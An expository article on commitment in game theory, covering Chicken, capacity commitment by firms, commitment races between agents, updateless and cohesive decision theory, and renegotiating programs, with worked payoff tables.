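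Repeated dealings can deter such breaches. Suppose each side gets R from a contract that both keep and P when neither does, and an agent can get T by breaking it once. If both sides stop cooperating for good after any breach, keeping the contract is better as long as the agent values the next contract at a fraction δ of the present one, where

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With R = 10 and P = 0, the caterer needs a δ of at least 1/3 to resist cheating for 15, but only 1/6 to resist skimping for 12. The threat of losing future business therefore deters small breaches more easily than large ones, whereas the customer's freedom to refuse a contract deters only large ones. But the proof assumes that both sides always find out about a breach, and a customer is much more likely to overlook a slightly smaller portion than a missing meal.

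## Committing before one knows enough

A commitment influences other agents only if they learn of it before they make their own choices, so an agent has a reason to commit early. But an agent that commits early knows less. A saver who fixes her future savings may misjudge her own needs, while an agent that deals with others may also find that they have already committed to something incompatible.

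### A game of Chicken

Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. Each can commit to going straight by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, or wait and see what the other does. If both commit, they crash and each gets −10. If only one commits, he gets 4 and the other, who has to swerve, gets 1. If both wait, each gets 3.

A driver who shows the other that his wheel is gone wins, because the other would rather swerve and get 1 than crash and get −10. The decision is harder if he can't tell whether the other has already committed. If p is the probability that the other has, committing has an expected value of 4(1 − p) − 10p, or 4 − 14p, and waiting has an expected value of 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p. Committing without knowing is therefore better only if p is below 1/12, or about 8%.

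| Chance that the other has committed | Commit blind | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4 | 3 |
| 5% | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 8.3% | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 50% | −3 | 2 |

Committing gains a driver 1 if the other driver waits and loses him 11 if the other has committed. If a crash were worth −100, committing would raise his expected payoff only if p, the probability that the other driver has committed, were below 1/102.

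When both drivers reason this way and predict each other correctly, they can behave alike only if each commits one time in twelve. They then crash once in 144 games. Each averages 2.83, which is less than the 3 they would get if neither could commit. The result can be much worse if they misjudge each other. For example, two drivers who each think the other has a 5% chance of committing will both commit and crash.

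A driver can also check what the other has done before deciding. At p = 5%, an instant check has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.85, compared with 3.3 for committing blind. But if the check takes time, the other driver may commit during it, and this is more likely the faster he acts. If the chance of that is above about 19%, committing blind has the higher expected payoff.

The other driver also has to see the commitment clearly. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows that even slight noise in observing the first move can remove the advantage of moving first. Suppose the other driver is certain that you will yield but knows that he sometimes misperceives things. If he sees you throw your steering wheel out of the window, he will conclude that he saw wrongly and keep going. This argument applies only if neither driver randomises, because if he knew that you sometimes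 commit, he would have reason to trust what he saw.

### Firms that build before they know their costs

Economists have studied the same choice for firms entering a new market. A firm that builds a large factory first can discourage its rival from building much, but it has to build before it knows how good the market will be. *Pre-commitment and flexibility* (Spencer and Brander, 1992) compares the advantage of building first with the advantage of waiting to learn about the market. *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty* (Ruble, 2016) reports their finding that, with linear demand and costs, a leader should give up its head start if demand is volatile enough.

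This example is adapted from Ruble's, in which costs are uncertain instead of demand. Two firms sell the same product, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units they make. Capacity costs 50 per unit today, and that cost is equally likely to rise or fall by a given amount tomorrow. A firm that commits today does best to build 25 units, and its rival then builds less than it otherwise would. If both firms wait, they learn the new cost and build at the same time.

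| Possible change in cost | Average profit from committing | Average profit from waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 312.5 | 277.8 |
| ±10 | 312.5 | 288.9 |
| ±20 | 312.5 | 322.2 |

Uncertainty helps a firm that waits, because the firm can build a lot when capacity is cheap and little when it is expensive. The advantage of leading stays the same, so the firm should wait if the possible change is above about 17.7.

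These figures assume that a firm that builds today can't add capacity tomorrow, but Giovanni Maggi studied a leader that can. If the cost may change by 20, such a firm does best to build 15 units today, which is what a leader would build if it knew the cost would be high. If the cost turns out to be low, it adds another 8.3 units. Its average profit is 328.5, more than it would earn by either committing fully or waiting. Ruble restates Maggi's result that some early commitment pays for such a firm unless costs could rise so far that nobody would want to produce. An agent that can commit in parts can therefore start with the part it will want even if the news is bad.

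### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents can feel pressure to commit long before they know enough. He considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how a situation arose. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to any credible threat unless it fears for its reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the others do, so each agent wants to be first.

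Which agent commits "first" depends on what each knows about the other when it chooses, not necessarily on who acts earlier. An agent that can predict another's commitment may give in before the other has made it. Two agents can also each commit without knowing what the other is doing, as when both drivers in a game of chicken throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but have different ideas of what counts as bullying. Suppose they have to divide 100 units of something, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is 66.7 for A and 33.3 for B. If A treats any offer below 66.7 as bullying and B treats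 any offer below 50 that way, their demands add up to 116.7, and they end up in a fight even though each has adopted a principle that economists take seriously.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and think longer before committing. Kokotajlo answers that they would all gain if everybody did so, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the others. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. He thinks AI systems could find it easier, because they might bind themselves by changing their own code. But he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. He recalls once resolving to follow such a policy himself, and is now glad that he couldn't make the resolution binding.

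Repeated dealings can help with the problem, but they don't automatically remove it. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who divide something in every period. Each can stay flexible or pay a small amount to commit to a demand of at least half. If their demands are incompatible, both get nothing in that period. If both stay flexible, they divide it as they did the last time they avoided a clash.

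If today's division had no effect on later ones, no player would ever commit to demanding less than everything. Pei proves that when it does set a precedent, patient players can keep up a pattern in which both demand exactly half in almost every period, provided the payment for committing is small. A player could save that payment by staying flexible, but the other player might then demand everything, and that division would become the new precedent. This risk gives both a reason to keep insisting on half. The proof shows that such a pattern can last, but it does not show that players who start without one will reach it.

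### Acting on an earlier policy

An agent could try to avoid the race by treating itself as already committed. It would then choose updatelessly, which means following the policy that looked best before it made its observations, regardless of what it observed.

Suppose someone who predicts people well tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she pays you $1,000 only if she predicts you would have given her $100 on heads. It lands heads, and she asks for the $100. Paying now gains you nothing. An updateless agent still pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450, while a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

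A resolute agent would pay if it had planned to, but an updateless agent pays even if it first hears of the offer after the coin has landed, because it asks what it would have committed to had it considered the case in advance. This is why Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. An updateless agent can still use information, because its policy can depend on what it observes, as in "take an umbrella if it rains". But its observations don't change its view of which policy is best.

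In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) developed a rule of this kind in response to a puzzle by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The pieces are worth ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on to her. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. No single piece makes the difference between taking finitely many and taking infinitely many, so she does better to accept each offer. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

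Arntzenius and his co-authors replied that Eve's reasoning is sound and that she is merely unlucky to have no way of binding herself. Meacham objects that this amounts to saying that she would be fine in a different situation. A theory of choice should also work for agents who can't bind themselves, and he shows that one can. His cohesive decision theory evaluates whole strategies, which specify an act for every decision the agent could face, by

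CoEU(S) = Σ_w ic(w : S) · iu(w)

Here w ranges over the ways the world could be, ic(w : S) is how likely the agent initially thought w would be if it followed strategy S, and iu(w) is the value it initially gave to w. The agent then does whatever the best strategy specifies for its present situation. A strategy of taking the first hundred pieces is worth almost 1, so the rule permits Eve to stop there even if she made no plan beforehand.

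People have asked Meacham why an agent should choose by its initial beliefs when it has better ones now. He replies that the objection assumes the very point it is meant to prove, that the reasonable act is the one that looks best by current beliefs. Because using a person's actual first beliefs would be arbitrary, Meacham prefers the beliefs she ought to have had with no evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a single correct set of such beliefs.

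Meacham acknowledges that his rule also has odd results. It can require an alcoholic to go to a bar with friends, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she believes she will probably drink once she is there. The naive television viewer makes the same mistake when she turns the show on. Choosing the best overall strategy is safe only if the agent will follow the rest of that strategy.

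### Possibilities the agent never thought of

An updateless agent relies on the beliefs it had before its observations, which may leave out some possibilities. Being unaware of a possibility is different from thinking it unlikely. A person who doesn't know a rule of a board game hasn't considered that rule at all, let alone judged it improbable.

Suppose Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first but knows how she will respond. An ordinary predictor goes straight if he foresees that she will swerve, and swerves if he foresees that she won't. Against him, she does best with a policy of never swerving, which gets her a payoff of 4. But there are also crazy predictors, who go straight whatever they foresee. They might want a crash, or follow a principle of fairness she has never heard of, so they need not be irrational.

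| Chance that the predictor is crazy | Never swerve | Swerve if he goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4 | 1 |
| 5% | 3.3 | 1 |
| 30% | −0.2 | 1 |
| 50% | −3 | 1 |

If she swerves whenever he goes straight, both kinds of predictor go straight and she always gets 1. Never swerving is better if the chance of a crazy predictor is below 3/14, or about 21%.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She adopts the policy of never swerving, expecting a payoff of 4, and then sees the predictor go straight. She had ruled this out, so she now realises that he might be crazy.

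If Alice is closed-minded, she keeps to the policy that looked best before she thought of crazy predictors, and crashes. If she chooses by what she now knows, she swerves and gets 1, but an ordinary predictor would foresee this and never swerve for her. Between these two is an open-minded version of updateless choice, in which she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors before the game began, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If her answer is 30%, she swerves.

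If her answer is 5%, she keeps going, even though an ordinary predictor would have swerved and she can now be almost certain of a crash. This is as hard to accept as paying the $100 after the coin has landed heads, and the argument for it is the same. The policy averages 3.3 instead of 1 across all the predictors she might have met.

Much therefore depends on a probability that Alice has to estimate after the fact. She will say 50% if she gives equal weight to every possibility she can name, but may say 1% if she thinks about how someone could come to want a crash. She also has to ignore what she has just seen, even though a predictor speeding towards her makes crazy predictors seem much more common than they did that morning.

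An ordinary predictor can exploit an open-minded Alice. If he foresees that going straight will make her think of crazy predictors, give them a 30% probability and swerve, he goes straight. She then gets 1, although he would have swerved for a closed-minded player. She could protect herself by being open-minded only when nobody can exploit it, but in this game that means never swerving, which is worth −0.2 by her revised estimate. She can't always follow the best policy by her revised beliefs and also avoid being exploitable. Following the best policy seems more sensible, because at 30% she would have chosen to swerve even if she had known about crazy predictors all along.

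### Objections to keeping a way out

Some critics object that any way of revoking a commitment weakens it. If Alice is willing to swerve, she does 3 worse against an ordinary predictor, getting 1 instead of 4, but 11 better against a crazy one. The objection therefore holds only if crazy predictors make up less than 3/14 of the predictors she might meet.

That proportion may not be fixed, however. Alice can't tell a crazy predictor from an ordinary player who managed to commit before her. As more players race to commit, she should be willing to swerve more often, which gives others more to gain by racing. Someone could also threaten her just to make her aware that people like him exist. Defenders of open-mindedness reply that others can influence her this way only by bringing up possibilities she would have wanted to consider anyway. This is a good answer if her reconstructed probability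 is independent of the threat. If the threat leads her to believe that such people were always common, others can gain by threatening her, much as they could by racing to commit.

Weaker commitments can also change how others behave, and whether those others benefit depends on the kind of game. In *Essays in oligopoly theory*, Dragan examined firms that announce a plan and can depart from it at a cost. This flexibility increases competition and benefits the public when the firms choose quantities, but it makes collusion easier when they choose prices.

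Another difficulty is that an agent can learn some facts just by thinking. Suppose the $1,000 offer depends on whether the trillionth digit of π is even, instead of on a coin. The digit is already fixed, but you don't know it, so a policy of paying looks as good as it did with the coin. Should you still pay after you have calculated the digit? If so, you have to act on the beliefs you held before you did the calculation, and nobody has a satisfactory account of what those beliefs should be.

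The same difficulty arises in bargaining, because much of what an agent knows about its opponent comes from reasoning. If Alice thinks about the other driver, she may conclude that he will have committed to going straight, and then she will want to swerve. If he can predict that, he has a reason to commit. She may therefore prefer to commit before thinking about him. One proposal is that an agent should ignore its observations when evaluating policies but accept the results of its own calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, but others who commit before thinking may be able to exploit it.

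*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence, suggested instead that an agent could resist influence by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. He still hoped, more modestly, that his method could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

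Updateless agents can also remain trapped by poor initial beliefs. Each of the two drivers thinks the other has a 5% chance of committing. If they are updateless, each may decide from that belief to ignore anything he later learns about the other, because responding to such news would encourage the other to commit. If both decide this, neither will respond to evidence that the 5% estimate was wrong, and each will get −10 from a policy he had valued at 3.3.

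An updateless agent can't avoid this by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, others can influence it again. If it doesn't, the agent is still relying on its initial beliefs. Letting its actions depend on more information helps the agent respond well to others but also gives them more influence over it, and no single rule strikes the right balance for every set of initial beliefs. The agent may still do well in practice if it can identify kinds of information that are usually safe to act on, such as the rules of the game or the state of the road.

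### Conditional commitments and renegotiation

The drivers' commitments are dangerous partly because they apply no matter what the other driver does. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) contrasts two models. In a 2009 model by Renou, each agent commits to choosing from a smaller set of actions, which can help if it rules out a threat that kept others from cooperating. In a 2010 model by Kalai and colleagues, agents make their commitments conditional on each other's. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can then each commit to cooperating if the other has made a matching commitment, and neither gains by withdrawing.

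Conditional commitments can still clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, consider agents that submit computer programs able to read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. Slot 1 is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, slot 2 reverses those values, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the programs choose different slots, there is no meeting and both sides get 0.

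Suppose each side expects the other to submit a program that will accept a less preferred slot if it has to. Each then expects to do best by submitting a program that accepts only its own side's favourite slot. Both do so, and the meeting doesn't happen. Being able to read code doesn't help, because each side chose its program before it could see the other's.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' solution is a program that can renegotiate. It starts with a default, such as insisting on slot 1, and works out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults. If the result is bad for both and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, each follows its default. For example, both could propose slot 3 whenever their defaults clash, and each would get 1 instead of 0.

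They prove that a player will always be willing to use some program of this kind if it expects no punishment for doing so and prefers renegotiation when the expected payoffs are equal. Under similar assumptions, each player can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in the meeting example. An outcome is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. Falling back to this level is safe because it never gives a stubborn opponent more than complete surrender would. The players may fail to agree on anything better. The proofs also assume that the programs can read each other perfectly, which real negotiators can't do. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for improvements that use commitments others can verify afterwards.

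Renegotiation makes a clash less harmful, which could encourage agents to risk one. Suppose the two drivers can renegotiate after both have committed, so that a clash gives each of them a payoff f greater than −10. Each driver will then commit with probability 1/(2 − f), as long as f is no higher than 1.

| What a clash is worth to each driver | How often each commits | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
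| −10 | 8% | 2.83 |
| −4 | 17% | 2.67 |
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | Always | 1 |

Making clashes less harmful leaves both drivers worse off, because they commit much more often. This is consistent with DiGiovanni and colleagues' result, because that result compares a default with the same default plus renegotiation. If the drivers kept committing one time in twelve, raising the value of a clash from −10 to 1 would increase their average payoff from 2.83 to 2.91.

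An agent that wants others to renegotiate with it therefore has to convince them that it won't become more aggressive as a result. One way is to make the same demands whether or not the other side is willing to renegotiate. A stricter condition is to make only the demands it would have made if it had never expected renegotiation. Others can check the weaker condition by reading the agent's program. The stricter one is harder to check because it concerns what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose. An agent might meet it by settling its demands before it learns that renegotiation is possible, or by leaving them to someone who would suffer the full harm of a clash. In 2026, researchers were still trying to establish whether the weaker condition is enough.
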